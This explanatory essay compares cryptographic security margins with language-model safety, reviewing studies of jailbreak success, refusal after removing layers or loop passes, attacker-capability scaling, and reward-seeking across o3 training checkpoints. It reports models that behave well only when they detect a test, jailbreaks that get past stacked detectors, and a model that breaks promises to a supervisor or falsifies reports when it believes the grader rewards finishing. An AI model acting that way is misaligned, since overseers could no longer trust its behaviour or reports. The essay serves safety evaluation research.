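Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues note that many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even when the answer is useless. A defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss everything the judge misses. People without the right expertise also struggle to tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. Benchmarks also differ in which failures they include. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) mentions some that treat respect for copyright as a security property.

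Also, a cipher has a security margin only if its full version is still unbroken, and many full models have already been broken. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation three kinds of jailbreak needed, on average, to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The highest figure in their main results was about 521 trillion operations, or roughly 2^49. A practical attack on a cipher can use up to around 2^64 instructions, about 30,000 times more. Some attacks never reached a 50% success rate, but each had only ten attempts per request. The models were small and had public weights, so the figures don't apply directly to the largest commercial systems. Still, a cryptographer would consider a cipher with these results broken and give it no margin.

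One could define a break less strictly, for example as harmful help on more than 1% of requests. Some models would then have a margin, but its size would depend on the percentage chosen.

The failure that matters may also lie outside the model. Developers often add separate filters that check requests and answers. Removing layers from the model doesn't change these filters, so testing the weakened versions reveals little about the filters. If an attacker's easiest route is through a gap in the filters or a tool the model can use, a margin measured in layers or passes is irrelevant.

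### Failed attacks on a target that changes

AES has not changed since 2001, so each failed attack adds to the evidence about the same cipher. Rando and colleagues note that developers of closed models often update them without announcement, sometimes in response to new attacks. An attack may fail only because of a recent patch, and researchers can't always tell which version they tested.

A failed attack is also weaker evidence of security when the available attacks are weak. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, automated attacks typically succeed well under 100% of the time even against models with no defenses, and human attackers still do better. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a study of 12 recent defenses that had reported almost no successful attacks. When other researchers designed attacks specifically for each defense,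 the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

A model may also respond to the test itself. A cipher computes the same function for an attacker as for anyone else, whereas a model's behavior depends on everything in its input, including any sign that someone is testing it. In *The Adversarial Mind*, the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, recalled an example from OpenAI in which a model wrote in its reasoning that the user seemed to be trying to trick it. Detecting such attempts is useful against real attackers, but it becomes a problem if the model behaves well only because it has detected a test.

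If a model's weaker, reduced variants can't recognize a test but the full model can, the variants will show how they normally behave and the full model may not. Measured safety could then improve steadily from the weakest variant to the full model while actual safety didn't. More testing of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Comparisons by people who know both fields

Carlini is well placed to compare the two fields. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* credits him and Milad Nasr with the AI-assisted result on AES, and his doctoral adviser, David Wagner, helped devise the slide attack. His comparisons have mostly been unfavorable to machine learning.

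Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, surveyed defenses for image classifiers, most of which other researchers had quickly broken. Carlini's slides (2019) for the talk contrast the attack success rates that different fields accept, an idea he credits to the computer scientist David Evans:

| Field | Attacker's chance of success | Broken if it reaches |
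|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Computer systems | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1, or 50% | 2^0, or 100% |

The last row is deliberately exaggerated, but cryptographers do react to a tiny loss of strength in a cipher that nobody can break in practice, while machine-learning researchers have accepted defenses that often fail. Carlini concludes in the slides, "We are crypto pre-Shannon", a reference to Claude Shannon, whose work in the 1940s gave cryptography a mathematical theory.

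Three years later, Carlini (2022) argued in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* that cryptographers had a cipher as good as AES within about six years, while machine-learning researchers, after a longer period, were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. He did think the field had learned how to test a defense properly.

That progress may not carry over to language models. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, Carlini said that he could tell within two days whether a defense for an image classifier worked, but that he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model. Even for images, where testing is easier, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers and made little headway. He showed a defense from a leading security conference that he had defeated by changing one character in its authors' attack code,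 which reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack to 5%.

*The Adversarial Mind* suggests a reason why ciphers are easier to secure than models. A cipher only has to resist attack, while a model has to be useful first and resist attack as well. It also calls analogies between fields "fraught", because the differences probably outnumber the similarities.

A model's layers behave somewhat like rounds in one kind of attack, where the attacker tries to work out the model's weights from its answers. In *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini described the model in such an attack as a function with a key, where the weights are the key. One method he helped develop closely resembles differential cryptanalysis. It works on small networks of up to about eight layers, after which small rounding errors build up and spoil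 the calculation. A different method works on large commercial models but recovers only the last layer.

Extra layers therefore make this attack harder, although no designer added them for that purpose. The attack also threatens the secrecy of the weights, but a model could answer every harmful request even if its weights stayed secret.

Another obstacle is that researchers often can't explain why an attack on a model works. In notes on computer scientist Boaz Barak's Harvard seminar, Cakar reports Carlini's remark that a security researcher can usually understand an ordinary attack after about a week, whereas some successful attacks on models remain unexplained. Cryptanalysts can study a seven-round attack and see what stops it at the eighth round. Without a similar explanation for an attack on a weakened model, researchers can't tell how far it is from working on the full one.

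### The case for keeping the comparison

AI researchers can still learn from the practice. Carlini pointed out in *The Adversarial Mind* that no one has proved AES secure against every attack. Designers spent decades addressing known weaknesses and proving that particular attacks would fail. Carlini thought the same approach might work in machine learning, though he would prefer a defense that someone could explain.

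Partial breaks can also be a useful warning when they don't give an exact security margin. Cakar's notes recount the history of MD5, a hash function designed in 1991. By 1993 cryptanalysts had found a weakness in one of its internal components, and in 1996 they broke that component more thoroughly. They broke the full function in 2004, and malware discovered in 2012 had used the weakness to forge a Microsoft certificate. Many people had dismissed the early results as academic. Those results were a good reason to start replacing MD5, although nobody could have used them to calculate the date of the full break.

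Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow a more modest idea from security, the work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to break a system. They add up the computation used by the target model, the judge, and any model that helps write the attack. This distinguishes a model broken on the first attempt from one broken on the tenth, which a success rate after ten attempts would treat as equal. Their measure is the closest published counterpart to the effort needed to break a cipher, and it doesn't require anything in the model to behave like a round. However, it is biased by model size, because running a larger model takes more computation, so part of the measured effort rises even if the number of attempts stays the same.

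Rando and colleagues make a related case for small, precisely defined problems, and mention jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix as a possible example. Researchers could measure progress on such a problem, though solving it wouldn't make a model safe. A field that can't solve the restricted version is also unlikely to solve the general one. Cryptographers have used attacks on shortened ciphers in much the same way.

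The most promising counterpart to a round may be a safeguard added to the network, rather than one of its own layers. In *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini compared the many rounds of a block cipher with several safeguards stacked around or inside a model, such as detectors that look for signs of harmful output. A detector adds protection without making the model more capable, so it avoids the main problem with counting layers. Labenz described an experiment in which attackers got past a single detector with little loss in the quality of the model's output. When the researchers placed detectors at every layer, the attackers still got past them, but the output was much worse. Detectors aren't identical units, though, and they may share a weakness. Carlini acknowledged that a fundamentally different attack might bypass them all.

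## What happens to safety when a model is made shallower

A layer adds ability as well as protection, so safety results for a shortened model can be interpreted only alongside measurements of what the model can still do.

### How many layers a model can lose

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed layers from seven models that had 32 to 80 layers each. They took out the run of neighboring layers that changed the model's internal state least, then retrained the model briefly to repair the damage. Scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge barely changed at first, then dropped suddenly to about 25%, which is what random guessing gives. The point of collapse varied widely:

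| Models | Share of layers removed at the collapse |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Other measures showed no such threshold. Math scores fell with any cut. After the brief retraining, the models' error at predicting the next word rose slowly and steadily, even past the point where the knowledge score collapsed. A multiple-choice score changes only when a wrong option becomes more likely than the right one, so it can miss gradual damage.

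The deeper layers were the easiest to remove, apart from the last one. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) suggests why. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the second half change the internal state much less than those in the first half. Skipping one of them affects the next word the model writes but has little effect on later words. These layers seem to adjust the probabilities of the next word without producing results that other layers build on. The model also didn't rely more on its later layers when problems were harder. Most of these measurements used only ten math problems, but *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse of depth in Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, with different kinds of training.

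Csordás and his co-authors also compared two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion weights. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. A layer therefore doesn't do a fixed amount of computation, even within one model family. Among eight models in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), those that made less use of their depth tended to tolerate losing more layers, though the paper calls this evidence only suggestive.

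A large model that has lost a few deep layers still gives similar answers to many questions, whereas ChaCha with one round removed produces output that bears no resemblance to the original. The shortened model is therefore an approximation of the full one, and its refusals may well be similar too. For that reason, we can learn little from them about the full model's safety margin.

Small models tolerate much less layer removal. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. All four kept at most 7% of their math score and 5% of their score at calling software tools correctly. Llama-3.2-1B lost both abilities almost completely with only two of its 16 layers removed. With one layer removed, it kept at least three-quarters of every ability they tested except math,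 where it kept 35%.

Some systems keep all their layers but let the model answer before reaching the last one. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) allows early answers only in the second half of the layers, because earlier layers are often overconfident in wrong answers. It uses them to limit the harm from misleading material in the prompt, since further processing can make that harm worse. Using more layers is therefore not always safer, at least for this kind of error.

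### Refusal after layers are removed

The four models that Dhoka and colleagues tested refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe requests before the cuts, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Math performance fell further, almost to zero.

The drop in refusals doesn't show that the shortened models were more dangerous, because the researchers counted refusals by looking for typical phrases and didn't check whether the other answers contained usable help. After being shortened, Llama-3.2-1B produced readable structured data for only 10% of the prompts that asked for it, so many of its answers to unsafe requests may also have been useless.

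Azizi and colleagues mainly studied looped models, but for comparison they also removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary 28-layer model, and tested whether it still refused harmful requests. To measure its judgment, they used its refusal gap, which is the share of harmful requests it refused minus the share of harmless ones. The gap is zero for a model that refuses everything or nothing. With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its math ability. A second ordinary model also kept more of its refusal gap than of its math ability after losing one layer.

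Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful help on 4.7% of harmful requests when cut to a quarter of its depth, compared with 8.9% at full depth. But the shortened model also solved none of the math problems. The scoring method counted 95% of its answers to harmful requests as refusals, and 99% of its answers to harmless ones. Azizi and colleagues describe it as neither refusing nor helping. A reader who saw only the harmful-help rate could wrongly conclude that removing layers made the model safer.

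In both studies, ordinary small models lost math ability faster than refusal. This is a problem for using the method to measure a safety margin. By the time the safeguards clearly fail, the model has lost much of the ability that made them necessary, so the test measures a damaged model that nobody would use.

Brief retraining can restore some of the ability lost when layers are removed, but the model's safety score then depends on the training data as well as the cut. Before the cut, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. After the cut and retraining on data that included examples of refusals, it again refused more than half of the harmless requests. With the same number of layers but those examples left out of the retraining, it refused 50% of the unsafe requests and 6% of the harmless ones.

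### Compression without removing layers

Developers also compress models by deleting individual weights or storing each weight less precisely. *SafeStart* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that deleting weights can change how a model responds to jailbreaks, while lower precision makes little difference for most models. *SafeStart* itself deals with models that contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each word. Using even fewer experts can save time but can also weaken refusal.

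*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts real refusals, incoherent answers and coherent harmful answers separately, so that a broken answer is not mistaken for a safe one. Safety fell sharply once somewhere between 30% and 50% of the weights were deleted. At lower precision, the model gave real refusals on 34% of prompts and incoherent answers on only 2%.

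Deleting weights can also make a model safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights linked to unsafe answers, and the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests rose from 56% to 93%. Whether a model becomes more or less safe therefore depends on which weights are removed as well as how many.

### Where refusal happens

The effect on safety may also depend on which layers are removed. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments that moved weights between versions of a model to find which weights carry refusal. The results pointed to layers 8 to 11 in two model families. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the internal signals for "this is harmful" and "refuse" were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in layers 20 to 28.

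Other studies suggest that refusal depends on later layers. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) proposes that Qwen and Llama models refuse in two stages, with the late layers signaling the refusal. In the vision-language study, the probability that a model's next word would begin a refusal was 0.05% at layer 12, 1.4% at layer 16 and nearly 20% by layer 37. These findings are compatible if the middle layers detect the harm and the later layers use that information to produce a refusal.

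If refusal depends more on some layers than others, removing the same number of layers can do very different damage depending on where they are. Position also matters in Skipjack, whose middle 16 rounds are much easier to attack than its first 16. But cryptanalysts usually shorten a cipher at one end, whereas model compressors remove the layers whose loss hurts ordinary performance least. Removing those layers may still damage refusal, particularly when the layers that matter least for knowledge are in the half of the network where refusal forms.

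Refusal may not depend on a few parts, though. When researchers removed the 30 components that seemed most important for safety from a heavily compressed vision-language model, it refused about as often (32.5%) as when they removed random components (32.6%). The compression may have already left little safety to lose, but the result is still a reason not to treat any one group of layers as the safeguard.

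### Fewer and more passes in looped models

Looped models avoid some of these problems because running fewer passes changes no weights and leaves no gap between layers. Zhu and colleagues, who made the looped Ouro models, published the first safety results for these models. They gave the models 330 harmful prompts and had another AI model rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Answers became less harmful as the number of passes increased from one to eight, although training used at most four. At four passes, the Thinking versions, which had extra reasoning training, got the worst rating on 0.9% of prompts for the model with 1.4 billion weights and 0.3% for the one with 2.6 billion.

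The improvement beyond four passes is hard to interpret because the models got worse at other things. The larger Thinking model solved 76% of a set of olympiad problems with four passes and 39% with eight. A model with such a large drop might also write less useful answers to harmful requests. This explanation fits the smaller Thinking model less well, since its score fell only from 72% to 67%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra passes help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and their plots of its internal state show the two groups moving apart.

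Azizi and colleagues measured harmful help and math at each depth, after discarding garbled answers:

| Model and measure | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, harmful help | 27.0% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 7.9% |
| Ouro-1.4B, math solved | 43.3% | 70.0% | 71.7% | 78.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, harmful help | 62.2% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, math solved | 30.8% | 69.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
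| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, harmful help | 34.4% | 5.4% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, math solved | 51.7% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 80.0% |

All three models give less harmful help with each added pass, much as a cipher gets stronger with each round. At two passes they keep most of their math ability, so the shortened versions are still useful and the comparison is fairer than with ordinary models. Removing passes also seems to weaken refusal before math ability, whereas in ordinary models math ability weakens first. The evidence that refusal weakens first is statistically clear only for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

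Even in this favorable case, the shorter versions predict the full one poorly. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the second pass cut the rate of harmful answers to about a third, and the third pass cut it to about a quarter of what remained. From those results, one might expect the fourth pass to cut the rate to a third or less, giving at most 1.8%. It was actually 3.8%, or about ten harmful answers out of 260 instead of five, so chance may explain part of the difference. The larger model improved greatly with its second pass and hardly at all after that. In AES, the work needed for an attack jumped at the last round that cryptanalysts could break, whereas here most of the improvement comes early and the rate of harmful answers then levels off above zero.

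### Why refusal fades with fewer passes

To find the cause, Azizi and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal state after one pass. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it ranked the harmful one higher 96% to 98% of the time, nearly as often as at full depth. Most of the information about harm is therefore already present after one pass. This doesn't fit easily with Zhu and colleagues' explanation, but their plots showed only the main directions in which the internal state varies, and a fitted classifier can find information that such plots don't show.

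The difference was in a pattern in the internal state that leads to refusal. After one pass, the pattern's similarity to the full-depth version was only 0.41 and 0.49 in the two smaller models, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. It was 0.84 in the larger model, which also lost the least refusal. Adding the pattern to Ouro-1.4B-Thinking after one pass raised refusals of harmful requests from 32% to 91% and refusals of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. In the other two models, both kinds of refusal rose by similar amounts.

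Part of the weakness at one pass therefore looks like a scaling artifact. The model has detected the harm, but the step that produces words can't handle the internal state well in the form it receives. This result helps explain how refusal works in the full model, but it doesn't show how close the full model is to failing.

Extra passes also do less than the comparison with cipher rounds suggests. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight looped models. In six of them, the first pass already settled 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer, and later passes mostly increased the model's preference for the same choice. The basic Ouro models, run for six passes, predicted the text of a prompt best after the third or fourth pass and then got worse. Only Huginn, which was trained with 32 passes on average, improved steadily.

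Even if later passes alter only a few tokens, refusal can change a great deal, because the first words of an answer often determine whether the rest is a refusal. Azizi and colleagues cite research that found safety training acts mainly on those first few tokens.

### Jailbreaks against different depths

All these looped-model results come from plain harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also tested the basic Ouro models with three automated jailbreak methods, and built separate attacks against each number of passes. The figures are the share of answers that a classifier judged harmful:

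| Model and type of request | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, plain | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B, jailbreak | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B, plain | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B, jailbreak | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

Under attack, the one-pass version of the smaller model gave harmful answers half as often as the full model. Even on plain requests, safety doesn't improve steadily with more passes here. Two passes is the worst setting for the smaller model and the best for the larger one. Azizi and colleagues found a steady improvement in Ouro-1.4B and a much lower rate of harmful help at full depth (7.9% against 24.4%). The two teams used different prompts and judges, and Azizi's team discarded garbled answers.

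A lack of ability may explain why one pass looks safer under attack. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, about 40% of Ouro-1.4B's answers to harmful requests at one pass were too garbled to score, and garbled text is unlikely to count as harmful help. But in their own jailbreak tests, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking was less safe at one pass. At full depth, a fixed jailbreak wording raised its rate of harmful help from 8% to 72%. At one pass, the rate was 45% without the wording and 83% with it. Whether a shallower model is safer under attack seems to depend on the attack and the version of the model.

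Attacks designed for one depth also work at others. In a version of Ouro-2.6B with further safety training, attacks designed for two passes succeeded 66% of the time against three passes, slightly more often than attacks designed for three (63%). The extra pass was no obstacle to these attacks, whereas a cipher's remaining rounds provide a margin because an attack on seven rounds can't simply be run against eight.

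### How training changes the pattern

After safety training, a shallower model can be safer or less safe than a deeper one. When Wang and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B on examples of safe answers, jailbreaks succeeded 20.5% of the time with one pass, 3.3% with two, 28.8% with three and 42.5% with four. By this measure, the two-pass version was about 13 times safer than the full four-pass model, but it also refused 63% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, while the full model refused 1%.

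Azizi and colleagues ran the most informative comparison on Huginn, which has a much longer range of depths than Ouro. The released model gave harmful help on 46% of harmful requests, so the researchers gave it safety training in two ways. One version learned from its answers after the final pass, which is the usual method. The other learned from its answers at randomly chosen depths:

| Training | Harmful help at full depth | Harmful help with fewer passes |
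|---|---|---|
| Final pass only | 3.1% | 19.4% at 4 passes |
| Random depths | 1.9% | At most 4.0% at any depth |

The two versions are almost equally safe at full depth, but one is far less safe with four passes. That difference mainly reflects which depths the training covered, so it is weak evidence that the less safe version was much closer to failing. A developer could also improve a margin measured this way by training the shallow versions, without making the full model much safer. Cryptographers don't face this problem, because a designer can't strengthen seven-round AES without changing the rounds that the full cipher uses.

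Both the usual training and training at random depths reduced harmful help from Ouro-1.4B at one pass to about 1%, but the usual training did so by making the model refuse 87% of harmless requests. After training at random depths, the model refused 59%, and its math score at full depth was unchanged.

Tests at reduced depth still matter where people run models at reduced depth. Running fewer passes takes less compute, and Zhu and colleagues found that stopping after an average of 2.5 passes lowered a knowledge score only from about 67% to 66%. The models' own rules for stopping early offer no protection, since at the setting that stopped soonest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking used nearly the same number of passes on harmful requests (2.44) as on harmless ones (2.40). Azizi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of looped models publish safety results for a range of depths and do safety training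 at every depth at which the model will run.

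## What happens to safety with model size, training and thinking time

Developers seldom weaken a model by removing layers or passes. They are far more likely to have a smaller model from the same family, a copy saved partway through training, or a setting that limits how long the model reasons before it answers. People already use many of these versions, and the versions span a much wider range than the four passes of an Ouro model.

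### Tasks that larger models did worse

Larger language models do better at most things. In 2022, researchers ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which performance gets worse as models grow. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) describe the eleven winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling*. In one, called hindsight neglect, the model reads about a bet and must judge from the odds whether taking it was a good decision. The prompt starts with solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The question then describes a good bet that lost. Small models answered roughly at random, while larger ones increasingly judged the bet by its outcome and scored below chance.

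Wei and colleagues (2022) gave the same eleven tasks to Google's PaLM models in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*. The largest PaLM had 540 billion weights and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Results still fell with size on four tasks, but they fell and then rose on six and rose throughout on one. The paper suggests that a U-shaped task contains an easier task that distracts the model. Small models can do neither task, mid-sized models do the easier one, and only the largest ignore it and do the intended task.

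Anyone who had extended the contest's curves would have got the direction wrong for seven of the eleven tasks, predicting decline where performance improved. The opposite error is also possible, because the early part of a curve doesn't show whether it will later turn, either from worsening to improving or from improving to worsening. Most of these tasks test reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about safety itself.

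### Jailbreaks and the gap in ability

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how well one model could jailbreak another, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The 29 targets ranged from a Llama model with one billion weights to OpenAI's o3. The researchers first removed the attackers' own safety training, because models that have it usually refuse to take part. Each attacker used four published methods that imitate human persuasion and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. A separate model judged the answers. The researchers compared the models' abilities using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

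An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. The best attack on each target became gradually less successful as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, about 62%, and success fell rapidly above that level. Success therefore depended more on the gap in ability between attacker and target than on the ability of either.

To fit this S-shaped curve, the researchers converted percentages to log-odds:

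log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Each step of one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. On this scale the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line, which is much easier to fit and extend.

A model's resistance, measured this way, depends on who attacks it. Its margin shrinks whenever a more capable attacker appears, even though the model hasn't changed. A cipher's measured resistance also falls when cryptanalysts find better methods, as it did for seven-round ChaCha.

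Ability alone doesn't explain the trend, though. Developers don't publish how much computation they spend on safety training, so Panfilov and colleagues used the exam score as a stand-in for a target's defenses as well as its ability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, but later Llama models did not keep this advantage, so safety apparently declined within the series while ability rose.

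Panfilov and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who observed that weak models often fail to give harmful help because they can't do the task. Attack success should then rise before it falls as models become more capable, like the risk in the invented example with four versions of a model. The fitted curve has no such rise, perhaps because models with a billion weights can already handle many of the requests in the test.

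The researchers also checked whether a curve fitted to one family of models could predict results for models outside it. The Qwen2.5 curve did best, closely matching the results for the far stronger Gemini and OpenAI reasoning models. A cryptanalyst hopes to do roughly the same with a shortened cipher. However, the researchers could tell which family gave the best forecast only after testing the stronger models, so someone choosing in advance might have picked a worse one.

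The advantage of size may also depend on how much computation developers and attackers use. Panfilov and colleagues mention early evidence from Howe and colleagues (2025) that larger Qwen2.5 models resist one automated attack better than smaller ones. But when developers use more computation to train a model to resist attacks, and attackers use more to attack it, the attackers gain more.

### Fixes that carry over to larger models

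Small models may be better for testing remedies than for predicting failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to correct ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, and used the score to try again, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

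The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The researchers discarded any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

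They then applied the selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. For all ten failures, the larger models improved on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers had selected these methods using the small models' results on the same benchmark, so a second check is more convincing. In that check, another AI system tried to provoke bad behavior from each model in conversations of up to five turns. The trained models did better for almost every failure, at both sizes.

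This is good evidence that remedies developed on small models can transfer to larger ones. It doesn't show that a failure rate measured in a small model predicts the rate in a large one, because the researchers trained each larger model with the method afresh. The range of sizes is also modest. The starting models had at most 7 billion weights, so the largest model in the transfer test had at most about 33 billion. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion weights, but they developed those methods on the large models.

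Transfer also depended on how the agents measured success. When they optimized a single benchmark, the methods they found did not generalize.

### Four copies of o3 from one training run

Copies saved during a single training run make a cleaner comparison than separate models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared four copies of OpenAI's o3 saved from early to late in a run of reinforcement learning (training on scores from a grader, often an automatic program). The run focused on ability and included no safety training.

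The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, wanted to know whether o3 was learning to do what its users and developers want or whatever the grader rewards. They call the latter reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A boat-racing program hacked its reward by driving in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model can behave exactly as intended. For example, it may refrain from cheating on a programming task only because a grader would probably detect it.

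Therefore, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, good behavior can't show which kind of model produced it. Højmark and colleagues got around this by changing what the model believed. They trained one version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style and OpenAI's leaders prefer another. They trained a second version on documents with the two styles swapped. If each version writes in the style that its own documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader. They measured this as the difference between the two versions in the log-odds of using a given style.

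The researchers used three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another in every possible pair. This took 36 fine-tuned models for each copy of o3. To check the method, they had tried it on models trained to please one particular authority, and it identified that authority in most cases.

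Averaged over 14 coding tests, later copies of o3 sided with the grader more than early ones did, whichever authority opposed it. For pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader, the difference changed little, which suggests that the increase was not just because later copies were more responsive to the documents. Of the four tests that the researchers analyzed most closely, the increase was clear on two and mixed on the other two.

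### Why an early copy would have understated the problem

The most striking results come from a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The figures below show how often it did so after training on each set of documents:

| What the documents said about the grader | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
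| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

Compared with the opposite belief, the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise in the early copy and multiplies them by about 68 in the late copy. The gap in the rate of broken promises between the two beliefs is 16 percentage points in the early copy and 78 in the late copy, so a tester with only the early copy would have underestimated the late copy's gap.

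An ordinary honesty test could have been even more misleading. If the model had believed throughout that its grader valued honesty, its rate of broken promises would have fallen from 24% to 9% over the run, and training would have seemed to make it more honest. In fact, its honesty had come to depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward.

Before the early copy read any of the invented documents, it broke its promise far more often than in either row of the table. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty made both versions more honest. Training changed how strongly the model's behavior depended on the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

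Reading the models' written reasoning might not have revealed the change. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two copies from the run each mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts. But earlier work on the same run found that reasoning about graders became more common, so whether the written reasoning reveals the change depends partly on the test.

All this comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect. It isn't clear whether Olmo 3 differs from o3, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean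 only that the method needs adapting.

### How a rare habit becomes common

Researchers have begun to work out why training spreads some habits and not others. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. For a trait that each answer either has or lacks, the equation comes to

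change in p = p × (1 − p) × d,

where p is the share of answers with the trait and d is how much more strongly training favors those answers than the others, relative to the average.

A trait can become more common without causing high reward. In one set of experiments, only the quality of an answer affected its reward. A second trait still became more common when the researchers arranged for it to occur mostly in good answers, and rarer when they arranged for it to occur mostly in poor ones. A trait that no answer showed could not spread or decline, however closely it would have correlated with reward, because p was zero.

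The equation also explains why early measurements can be so uninformative. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.0099 when 1% of answers have the trait and 0.25 when half do, so with the same d the trait spreads about 25 times faster at the halfway point. Take a habit that starts in one answer out of 10,000, and suppose that each round of training doubles its odds:

| Rounds of training | Share of answers with the habit |
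|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 13 | 45% |
| 15 | 77% |
| 20 | 99% |

A tester who read 300 answers at the start would have a 97% chance of not finding the habit. After five rounds of training, the chance of missing it would still be 38%. Ten rounds after that, the habit would be the normal way of answering. Real training is less regular, but an early copy of the model can mislead testers in the same way.

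Reward-seeking may be particularly likely to spread like this because it is useful in so many situations. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that presents a toy model of the process, writes the expected reward on a task as

p × S + (1 − p) × L,

where p is the chance that the model reasons about the grader, S is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it doesn't. If S is larger than L, training raises p. But training also raises L as the model gets better at the task itself, and the advantage of thinking about the grader can disappear before p has risen far.

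Which process dominates depends on how varied the training tasks are. Skill at one task may not help with another, but working out what the grader rewards helps with nearly all of them, so each new kind of task favors reward-seeking more. In the toy model, reward-seeking takes over when the number of kinds of task is above a threshold. Below that threshold, it stays rare however long training lasts. The threshold is higher when reward-seeking starts out rarer.

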